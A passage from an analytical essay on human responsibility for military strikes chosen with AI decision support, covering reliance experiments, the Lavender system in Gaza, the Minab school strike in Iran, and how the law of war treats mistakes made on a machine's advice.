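| Easier to tell apart, weaker system | 87% | 85% |
| Easier to tell apart, better system | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close for the weaker system. The largest gap appeared when students who could hardly tell the lengths apart worked with the better system. This is nearly the case of the 70% major and the 90% software. The students should almost always have followed the coloured square, but they trusted their own eyes too much. They influenced the results more than predicted, largely by adding mistakes, and did worse than the system would have done alone.

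The predicted share in that case is 12% rather than zero because a student sometimes sees an extremely long or short rectangle and can rightly overrule the system. But such rectangles were rare, so even perfect use of them would hardly have improved the results. In the earlier example, graded confidence helps the major much more because she sees 40% of the vehicles clearly.

In a second experiment, 30 students worked on the hard version with two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones but weighed mistakes differently. One weighed them as the students did. The other hardly ever missed a defective item but flagged about 65% of the intact ones. The formula predicts that people should decide much more for themselves with the second system, and their measured share was 85%, compared with 43% with the first. A system set to flag almost everything suspicious therefore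 leaves much for a person to decide, but that is useful only if she can tell which flags are correct.

Most of the students were engineers, and they risked nothing worse than a lower score. They also learned after each decision whether they had been right, whereas an officer in a war may never learn whether the vehicle was a tank.

### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Suppose an officer ignores the software and tosses a coin for each attack. Her causal share would be 100%, because the system's answers would not help anyone predict her decisions. An officer who approves every recommendation without opening the video has a share of 0%. Both behave disgracefully. A third officer also has a share of 0%, although she studies every video with care, finds that it shows nothing useful, and follows the software because she has good evidence that it is reliable.

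The formula measures a person's share of influence on the outcome, averaged over many decisions. Blame also depends on what she could and should have done, so a share of zero excuses her only if no reasonable effort would have raised it. A board could compare an officer's actual share with the share a careful person would have had. If the officer's was 5% and the careful person's would have been 50%, the officer probably wasn't checking.

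The formula can also give too little credit. It counts only what is unique to the person, so agreeing with the software lowers her share even if she never looked at its answers. A major who is right 95% of the time and keeps the software switched off would score only 58%, because the software's answers would usually have matched hers.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a more realistic case, from a cheese factory in Israel. An alert tells the operator that a milk container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and walking over to check one that is empty costs 750 shekels in lost production. The operator should therefore always obey the alert, even if he suspects it is wrong,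 and his causal share is zero.

The researchers then told five employees about a case in which an operator on a busy shift had flushed a container after a false alert, ruining about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought that the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave similar scores. Five people are too few to prove a general tendency, but this looks like a moral crumple zone, with the nearest person taking the blame for a broken sensor.

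The supervisor did have an argument, because in the story the operator could have called the absent shift manager, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. The calculation omits this option and considers only flushing the container or walking over to it. Its result also depends on the price of milk. With the same error rate, the walk would be worthwhile if a false alert cost more than about 3 million shekels, some 600 times as much as the milk. If a false alert might kill a family, an officer could hardly defend skipping a 15-minute check on the grounds that the alerts are nearly always right.

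Boards of inquiry examine particular attacks, not averages. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes measuring, for a single event, how much of the information came from the person and how reasonable her choice was. In the paper's example, a system's alarm on its own would make a real signal 72% likely, and what the person sees on its own would make it 1% likely. Together they make it 8% likely. She ignores the alarm, and the signal turns out to be real. By these measures, she contributed 79% of the information, and her decision was entirely reasonable even though it was wrong.

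This measure is closer to blame because it depends on what she had reason to believe. But the calculation assumes that she knows the system's error rates, and the major in the town full of excavators did not. Someone also has to put numbers on the outcomes, including civilian deaths, and the reasonableness score changes with the scale of those numbers. In one of the paper's cases, the slightly worse of two options scores 78%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would lower that score to less than 10%, even though it changes nothing about the choice.

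*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers a rival formula that compares what someone did with an alternative action and accounts for what each party knew. According to *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people judging responsibility also consider a person's authority and duties, and whether she had a chance to prevent the error. A low causal share is therefore a reason to ask whether the army gave the officer a real decision to make, but it doesn't settle whether she is to blame.

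### Hard to find, easy to check

Finding a target and checking it are often very different tasks, but the example of the two advisers treats them as the same. Suppose an army has 10,000 satellite images of a forest, and 20 of them show a rocket launcher. At ten minutes per image, an analyst would need almost 1,700 hours to check them all. If software flags 200 images, including 19 of the 20 that show a launcher, she can check those in about 33 hours. She can recognise a launcher herself, but she needs the software because there are so many images.

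Fewer than one in ten of the flagged images shows a launcher. That is a very good record for advice on where to look, though it would be a terrible one for advice on what to attack. A false alarm takes up ten minutes of an analyst's time. If the software misses a launcher, people may die later as a result, but nobody attacks the wrong people because of the miss.

The dilemma is therefore weakest for targets that are hard to find but easy to verify. It remains for the man with the suspicious phone records, who is hard both to find and to verify. An explanation from the software won't necessarily help. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only if they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. An analyst can see whether the launcher rails highlighted by the software are in fact rails,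 but she has nothing comparable to look at when it lists the calls that raised the man's score.

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) similarly approve of narrow tools, such as one that works out from an image which areas a sniper could see from a given spot, but are much more sceptical of software that predicts uprisings or enemy attacks. They cite research showing that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated. Even a good search tool can fail in a new place. A model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. If a tool for finding launchers failed in this way, the analyst would notice the extra false alarms but not the launchers it missed.

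Warnings about civilians can also be valuable without being very accurate. Suppose a target list contains 100 houses, and ten of them shelter families that nobody has seen. Software warns about 26 houses, including six of those with families. If the staff postpone all 26 attacks, they spare six families and delay 20 attacks unnecessarily. The staff don't have to prove a warning right before acting on it, because a false one delays an attack and may let a target escape, which is usually less serious than killing a family.

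The danger is in the other 74 houses, where four families still live. Douer and Meyer distinguish *compliance* (responding to an alarm) from *reliance* (assuming that all is well when there is none). If the staff used to watch every house for two days and now watch only those with a warning, relying on the software could lead them to kill families they would otherwise have noticed.

Software can also match an address with the no-strike list, a register of schools and last month's reports, and show the officer the relevant page, which she can read in a minute. It can show her when two reports about a man are based on the same phone records. Probasco and colleagues describe a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, that is meant to improve analysts' conclusions by challenging them. Software of this kind adds to an officer's own grounds for a decision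 instead of replacing them.

### How many reviewers would it take?

Decision support saves officers time, but it helps them answer for attacks only if they spend some of that time checking its proposals. If a system proposes 1,000 candidates for attack a day and each should get a ten-minute review, the reviews take about 167 hours a day. Seven reviewers working around the clock could do this. With eight-hour shifts, the army would need 21 reviewers each day, and about 30 in total to give everyone two days off a week.

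If each candidate gets two minutes instead, the army needs only two reviewers at a time, about five fewer. That is a small reduction for an organisation that once put 2,000 people in a targeting cell. When an officer says that she had no time to look properly, the board should ask who decided how many people would share the work.

Staffing is only part of the problem. Ten minutes is long enough to look at a vehicle or read a register, but not to find out who lives in a house. Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the system, which can be scarcer than reviewers. To watch each of the 1,000 candidates for an hour, the army would need about 42 drones constantly in the air. With six, it could watch about 144 candidates a day. It could then attack only the candidates it has properly checked, or attack the others too and accept that nobody can answer for those attacks in the same way.

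Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that control lies mainly in the design of a system, and that human oversight in the moment cannot reliably rescue a badly designed one. This is plausible for decisions that take seconds. It is less convincing when reviewers have ten minutes and a separate source of information, since even one scout with binoculars made the major's targets far more reliable. An army can have both good design and enough reviewers, because if it can afford to build the system, it can usually afford the extra staff.

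### Can it be irresponsible not to use AI?

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues at the Netherlands Defence Academy and Tilburg University argue that the debate has concentrated on the machine's weaknesses at the moment of attack. They think it should also consider the machine's strengths, the strengths and weaknesses of people, and all the planning that comes before an attack.

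Meerveld and colleagues make a strong case against relying on people alone. Military planning involves much slow manual work, and planners have more data than they can digest. They fall into groupthink, or stick too closely to the first list of good positions they receive. Tiredness and time pressure make these errors worse. Software can analyse terrain, find objects in satellite images, help players in a war game see the enemy's point of view, and detect when a decision-maker's attention is wandering. Some of this analysis normally takes months. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that armies act irresponsibly and unethically if they ignore these abilities and so potentially put soldiers and civilians at greater risk.

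Filler argues that a commander may also have "dirty hands" if she knowingly sticks to a slower or less discriminating human process when well-constrained AI could reasonably reduce harm to civilians. To have dirty hands here is to bear some guilt for the harm her caution allows. If software would have warned her about the family in the house and she refused to use it because she distrusts computers, she should have to explain that refusal.

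Some of these benefits are easy to accept because they don't involve choosing whom to kill. A better terrain map or an alarm that wakes a drowsy officer leaves the decision with people and may help them make it well. But Meerveld and colleagues also include analyzing targets and estimating civilian harm. Their argument has to succeed separately for each use, because the usefulness of a good map doesn't show that software should suggest whom to attack.

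They also offer no comparison of civilian deaths with and without AI. Most of their examples describe what the software can do or might do in future. They acknowledge that models trained on past human decisions can inherit human biases, but add that uncovering a bias may teach an army something about its own record. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024), a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, rejects reliance on these systems for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Viveros Álvarez considers their risks and failings permanent and thinks they could worsen civilian suffering.

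Better accuracy would not settle this disagreement, because software may also change how many attacks an army makes. Meerveld and colleagues want the software partly so that an army can decide faster than its enemy. Suppose an army used to make 100 attacks a month and hit the wrong people in ten of them. Software halves the error rate to 5%, but it also finds so many targets that the army now makes 1,000 attacks a month, and 50 of them hit the wrong people. If the army had kept to 100 attacks, only five would have gone wrong. A duty to reduce harm to civilians could require the army to use the software for those 100 attacks, but that duty alone would not justify the other 900.

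## Who answered for the strikes in Gaza and Iran?

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software to attack more targets than their staffs could have prepared by hand. Anonymous officers and officials have revealed a lot about how the targeting worked, but much less is public about who approved any particular attack. Both governments dispute important parts of what has been reported.

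### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military acknowledged Gospel on its website in November 2023, writing that the system helped it produce targets quickly and that an analyst compared each recommendation with his own identification. Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff until January 2023, had already said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the machine produced 100 in a day.

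Most of the public evidence about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their account in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. They said Lavender gave most of Gaza's residents a score from 1 to 100 and at its peak marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a few hundred of these by hand and judged about 90% to be correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

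If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths. The officers said the software confused fighters with police and civil defence workers, people who shared a fighter's name, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. Most of these people would also be men, so checking the target's sex would have caught few of the mistakes.

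The army could have spent more than 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, which 30 officers working eight-hour shifts could complete in 26 days. In ten minutes, an officer could seldom have proved that a man was a fighter, but might sometimes have found out that his phone had changed hands.

The Israeli military denied that it uses artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The directives may well require this, but an officer with 20 seconds may not have complied. The denial about prediction is harder to accept. In a February 2023 talk, later reported by the Guardian, the head of artificial intelligence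 at Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known Hamas members. He said that the unit had used it in the fighting of May 2021. The talk shows that the military had used predictions of this kind, though it does not prove that Lavender worked in the same way.

### Who has answered for Gaza

The analysts were best placed to check Lavender's names, but by their own account they hardly did. Their commanders decided how much checking to require and reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant, which increased the danger to people nearby whenever Lavender named the wrong man.

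Military spokesmen have described the procedure in general terms, but no named officer has publicly explained why he approved a target that Lavender marked. No prosecution for such an attack is publicly known. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The charges concern starvation and attacks on civilians, not the use of targeting software.

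The army can investigate quickly when it wants to. On 1 April 2024 its drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen. Within four days it published its findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. Several of the dead were foreigners whose governments were demanding answers. Other cases have moved more slowly. The British charity Action on Armed Violence looked at 52 cases up to June 2025 in which the military had said it was investigating or would investigate alleged harm or wrongdoing by its forces. It found one prison sentence, for a soldier who had abused detainees.

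### A missile on a school

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Associated Press found in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that teachers had heard bombs were falling on Tehran and had phoned parents to come and get their children. Some parents were at the school when the missile hit.

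Reported death tolls differ. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that evening that they had at least 108 bodies, and state media soon reported 168 dead. Iranian officials later said more than 175 had died. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's report for CNN, cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, spent months identifying the victims and has named 157 (123 children aged 13 or under and 34 adults). It puts the total between 157 and 168. This is the most reliable count because it rests on names. If it is right, 168 cannot be the number of children killed, and may be the total death toll, which later accounts repeated as the number of children.

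Nobody seriously disputes that a missile hit the school, but there is disagreement over whose it was. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary American military investigation had found the United States responsible. Video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us", and in July he conceded to Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

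### How the building stayed a target

The school building had once belonged to the naval base, which is run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by the New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Workers also took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directs the war, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Associated Press also places the school inside the same outer walls as a Guards base. Both descriptions are compatible with the images, since a fenced school can stand inside a larger military compound. But the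 base's military use did not make the school a lawful target. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) noted that nobody had offered evidence of a military objective on the school grounds.

Accounts differ on what the planners thought the building was. One person told the Washington Post that the planners had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026). Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the planners had mistaken the school for the depot. The New York Times' sources said the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data, had coded the building as military, and that Centcom officers had used this data, which was old, to set the coordinates. If so, the missile probably hit the building it was aimed at.

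The table lists the chances to correct the entry. Reporters have published the satellite evidence, but the account of what happened inside the military comes mostly from anonymous sources.

| When | Chance to notice | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Images showed a fence, new entrances and a play area | The target database kept its old entry |
| 2019 | An analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school | The note went into a tool with no link to the target database |
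| After 2019 | Analysts reviewed the site several more times | Nobody updated the database |
| Before the first strikes | Warnings in the targeting software marked the intelligence as out of date | Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" |
| The last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers would normally look over each target again | It is unclear what they looked at |

The details of the analyst's note come from a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The main target database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entries, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its replacement is years late. An American official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier, but that this had not been shared widely enough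 among the agencies. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that staff had kept revalidating the school as a target.

If CNN's three sources are right that warnings were bypassed, this was the most serious failure before the strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the software used to develop targets included warnings that staff needed to re-verify old intelligence. Commanders who overrode these warnings did not know that the building was a school, but they had good reason to know that they might be wrong. Their ignorance is a much weaker excuse than that of the major who was never told that the test result she trusted was misleading.

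### Did AI contribute?

The wider campaign relied heavily on AI. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which then included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's sources. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Cooper confirmed that his command was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but said that humans would always make the final decision.

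None of this shows that AI selected the school. Officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame. They said new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they described as human error. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades.

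Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames human analysts more strongly. His sources said the compound had probably been on such a list for years, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. Computer vision software could have compared old and new photographs, but reviewers would normally have requested this only after noticing something odd.

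That last claim is plausible but untested. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old and concern recognising objects, a different task from spotting changes between two photographs. Still, they show that nobody could assume the software would detect what analysts had missed. The software could also have searched the old database without analysing any photographs.

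Klare's article contains the most direct suggestion that AI was involved. He writes that a preliminary Centcom assessment found the school had ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. But the New York Times' detailed account of the preliminary findings contains nothing like this, and Klare himself calls AI's role in the strike unclear, so his sentence is too weak a basis for concluding that software chose the school. However, most of the people who blame human error are anonymous, and some may have wanted to protect a system the military depends on.

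The argument becomes clearer if we separate several ways in which software could have contributed:

- It could have looked at the building and mislabelled it. No published evidence supports this.
- It could have taken the old entry from the database, ranked it highly and shown it to a commander as a current target. This would fit both the reports about Maven and the reports about the database, but nobody has published records showing that it happened.
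- It could have produced so many targets that staff had less time for each one. The Washington Post's sources said that the speed and scale of the campaign may have left older targets without fresh vetting, though they did not blame Maven alone.

In the second case, blaming "humans, not AI" would be misleading. Humans would have made the original mistake, but the software would have turned an old record into a recommendation, and its tidy display would have hidden how little anyone knew about the building. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument, warning against asking only whether an AI mistook a school for a military site, because AI can also amplify existing failures and make them routine within an institution.

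Armies can make this mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the upkeep of databases had suffered because his staff was stretched too thin. Lawfare similarly argues that the main problem at Minab was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets rather than the use of AI.

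To settle the question, investigators would need to establish when the school first entered the list for this campaign, whether Maven ranked it, and what the commander who approved it saw on the screen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that "a human made that final call, not Claude." But he also said that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). His remark describes how the system is supposed to work, so we cannot learn from it how much the human knew.

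### Too few people to check

Some failures at Minab had more to do with staffing than with records or software. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the DIA. Retired General Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counter-terrorism. He also thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

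Hegseth then cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. House Democrats wrote on 8 October, in a letter published by Representative Crow's office (2026), that Centcom's team for this work had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one full-time employee. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had gone from more than 30 staff to seven. Wes Bryant, a former official there, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped its work updating the no-strike lists.

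The cuts cannot explain the original mistake, because the building changed hands about a decade earlier and the analyst's note dates from 2019. Bryant also said the no-strike list was known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon. But the cuts removed people who might have found the error before the war began.

Even a small team could have reviewed many of the targets. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days would have needed about two weeks to spend ten minutes on each of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days. A real review would have looked different, because many of those targets emerged only during the fighting and some would have taken much longer than ten minutes. Still, the administration had spent weeks planning the attack. The senators who wrote to Hegseth in July made the same point about the warnings that commanders had reportedly ignored.

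### What happened to the inquiry

The military knew early on that it had probably hit the school. According to Cohen, it finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. An American official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace it, because the case needed someone independent of the agencies involved. Cohen's other sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

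They also suspected a political motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment of this kind had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat. This is an allegation, and the wish for an independent inquiry could also explain the decision, though not why the inquiry's findings remained secret for so long.

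A general from outside Centcom led that inquiry and reportedly submitted a report in April. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so some people have had to explain themselves inside the military. But Centcom restricted the results to a few officers. One official said further examination was needed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. Cohen's sources pointed out that commanders still attacking Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

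Congress has asked repeatedly for the findings:

- On 12 March, 121 members of the House wrote to Hegseth. The department replied that Centcom would share the results once the investigation was complete.
- In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the report. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) covers the proposal, which would bind him only if it became law.
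- On 13 July, 25 senators demanded the full investigation, a public version and a plan to prevent another such strike within a week, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was still under way.
- On 24 July, Kaine asked who still had to approve the report and what procedures let analysts raise concerns about a target.
- On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

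The House members wrote on 8 October that the department had still neither publicly accepted responsibility nor released its findings. They asked it to say by 26 October when it would release them, and whether American forces had carried out a strike on 1 September that killed five people at a wedding in Kuhestak. Lawmakers from both parties want answers. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told the Associated Press that Congress had received too little information and that he expected a full report.

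The department has moved much faster before. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. It later decided to punish nobody, whereas the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees after the Belgrade bombing. Congress and the families can hardly judge whether consequences are fair without an explanation, though an explanation does not guarantee that there will be any consequences.

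Hegseth, Cooper and Trump have all spoken about the Minab strike, but none has explained why it was approved. The Washington Post reported that approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or someone higher for sensitive targets, but it could not establish who approved this one. No officer or official is publicly known to have been disciplined for the decision. Human Rights Watch rejects the description of the strike as a "blameless mistake" and wants those responsible disciplined or prosecuted. Whether anyone committed a crime depends on what they knew and intended.

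### An easy check that nobody made

Minab was one of the easier cases. The target building had stood in the same place for years, and nobody had to infer a stranger's loyalties from his phone records or decide within seconds whether an object was a rifle. An analyst could have seen a playground in a recent satellite image or found the school's website. One analyst apparently did recognise the change in 2019.

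The check would also have been independent, because the photographs and the website did not come from the target database. This makes Minab very different from the attacks that Lavender reportedly recommended, for which independent evidence may not have existed. In Minab's case, the people approving targets either did not look at this evidence or did not recognise what it showed.

An army therefore cannot assume that an attack is safe to approve because its facts are easy to verify. People may even be more careless when the facts are easy to check. Each agency that handled the entry could assume another had already checked it, as the planners did before the Belgrade strike, and a building that has been on a list for ten years can seem better verified after each review even if the reviewers only reread the same old entry.

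The analyst who wrote the note deserves no blame for a missing connection between two databases. The officials who ran those databases had known about deficiencies since at least 2020, when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed them out, according to The Decoder. They may be at fault for leaving known weaknesses in place, but they did not choose to attack the school. If the reports are accurate, commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, a choice that contributed much more directly to the deaths. They could have postponed strikes on fixed sites until somebody had looked at new images, because a day's delay would not have lost them the target.

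## Does the law hold individuals to account for mistakes made on a machine's advice?

If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the missile hit the school in Minab, they very probably broke the law of war, but they may not have committed a war crime. The law requires attackers to check their targets, and an officer can breach that duty by being careless. But to convict her of a war crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove that she meant to attack civilians or knew that she was doing so. People who follow a machine's wrong advice seldom intend to attack civilians or know that they are doing so.

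### What attackers must check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an ..." to do everything feasible to verify a target. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard this duty as customary law, which binds both states anyway.

The word "feasible" leaves room for argument. The states that negotiated the Protocol took it to mean practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The lawyer Renato Wolf, in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, interprets this as weighing the civilians a precaution would spare against its military disadvantages, such as delay. Suppose an extra day of computing would halve the number of people a system wrongly marks as fighters. The delay would protect 100 people if the system wrongly marks 200 in every 1,000, but only five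 if it wrongly marks ten. The army has a much weaker excuse for not waiting in the first case, and hardly any excuse in either case if it could wait without losing the targets.

Wolf argues that the duty begins long before an officer sees a recommendation. Someone has to decide which groups the army may lawfully attack, whether people or software will sort residents into members and non-members, and which features will count as evidence. Carrying ammunition for an armed group can itself make someone a lawful target, whereas frequently changing phones is only a *proxy*, a sign that tends to go with membership. Even a uniform is a proxy, though usually an excellent one. An army that builds a target list on weak proxies without measuring how often they mislead has failed to take a feasible precaution, even if an officer later reviews every name.

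Someone also has to decide how high a score puts a person on the list. In one of Wolf's examples, a list of only those people who show every feature is 99% correct but misses half the fighters. A lower threshold would include more fighters but also more civilians. A staff officer who sets the threshold for a campaign is probably planning attacks under Article 57, while an engineer who set it at a contractor's office two years earlier probably isn't.

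Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that commanders must assess the reliability of software that filters intelligence reports, just as they must assess the reliability of the reports themselves. It cites a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal. The committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. It added that a few failures do not prove an army's precautions inadequate if those precautions work in a very high percentage of cases. An army might cite that remark to defend accurate software, but not to defend an officer who skipped an easy check.

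Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an approved attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

### How much doubt is too much?

Article 50 of the Protocol requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for buildings that normally serve civilians, such as schools and houses. Neither article gives a percentage for how much doubt is enough. Taken literally, they would forbid an attack on the man at the farmhouse however good the evidence was, because a score of 0.87 leaves some doubt, and even a score of 0.99 would leave some.

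Britain and the United States don't presume civilian status whenever there is any doubt. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Under the American law of war manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives.

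On either approach, 0.87 is first a reason to check further. If further checks are impossible, the officer must decide whether a 13% chance of killing a civilian by mistake is substantial doubt. It surely is when the man poses no immediate threat. But there is no official threshold, so an officer who decides otherwise can argue that she applied the rule and merely reached a different conclusion.

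### What turns a mistake into a crime

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the best-known definitions of war crimes. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it. The court can try crimes committed in Gaza because Palestine has joined, but it would need Iran's consent or a UN Security Council referral to try anyone for Minab. Lawyers elsewhere still use the definitions as a guide, and many countries have copied them into their own law.

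The most relevant of these crimes are intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. The word "clearly" sets a higher threshold than the ordinary rule of proportionality. The Statute includes the second crime only for international conflicts.

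Under Article 30 of the Statute, a prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to do what she did, and that she either meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The prosecutor must also prove that she knew the relevant circumstances, for example that the people in the building were civilians.

Article 32 excuses a *mistake of fact* if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. An officer who believes that a school is a barracks, for example, does not know the relevant circumstance. For Scharf and Bazzy, the issue is whether the officer's reliance on faulty output was a reasonable mistake. But under Article 32, an honest mistake excuses her even if it was unreasonable, although judges will find it harder to believe that a very unreasonable mistake was honest.

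For the crime of disproportionate attack, the Elements of Crimes, which guides the court's judges, requires that the attacker personally judged that the harm would be clearly excessive. An officer who approved a strike because the software displayed "proportionate" breached her duty to weigh the harm herself. But because she never judged the harm excessive, she may not have committed the crime if the requirement is read literally.

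Superiors face a stricter rule. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

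But command responsibility applies only if the subordinates have committed a crime. If a colonel gives her analysts 20 seconds per target and they honestly mistake a bakery for a barracks, they have committed no crime, so command responsibility does not make her a war criminal. She has probably still breached her own duty to verify the targets, since she planned the attacks.

### Is recklessness enough?

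An officer is *reckless* if she realises that a building may be a clinic and attacks it without a good reason for taking that risk. She is *negligent* if the possibility never occurs to her but would have occurred to a careful officer. An officer who follows a recommendation rarely knows that it is wrong, but she often knows that it might be. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime therefore matters more for decision support than for most other ways of choosing targets.

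Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this word covers recklessness but not mere negligence. It was trying Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at the people of Sarajevo for almost two years. The prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed that the victims were combatants. The judgment is good authority for the standard, but Galić's campaign was clearly not a series of honest errors, so the case is little guide to how judges would treat a careless analyst.

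The ICC, by contrast, has mostly required more than recklessness. In a 2008 ruling cited by the lawyer Marta Bo, its judges held that the crime of attacking civilians requires direct intent. In later cases, judges held that Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes recklessness and that the accused must have been virtually certain of the result. Scharf and Bazzy agree with scholars who think the Statute allows liability for *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a serious risk and accepts it.

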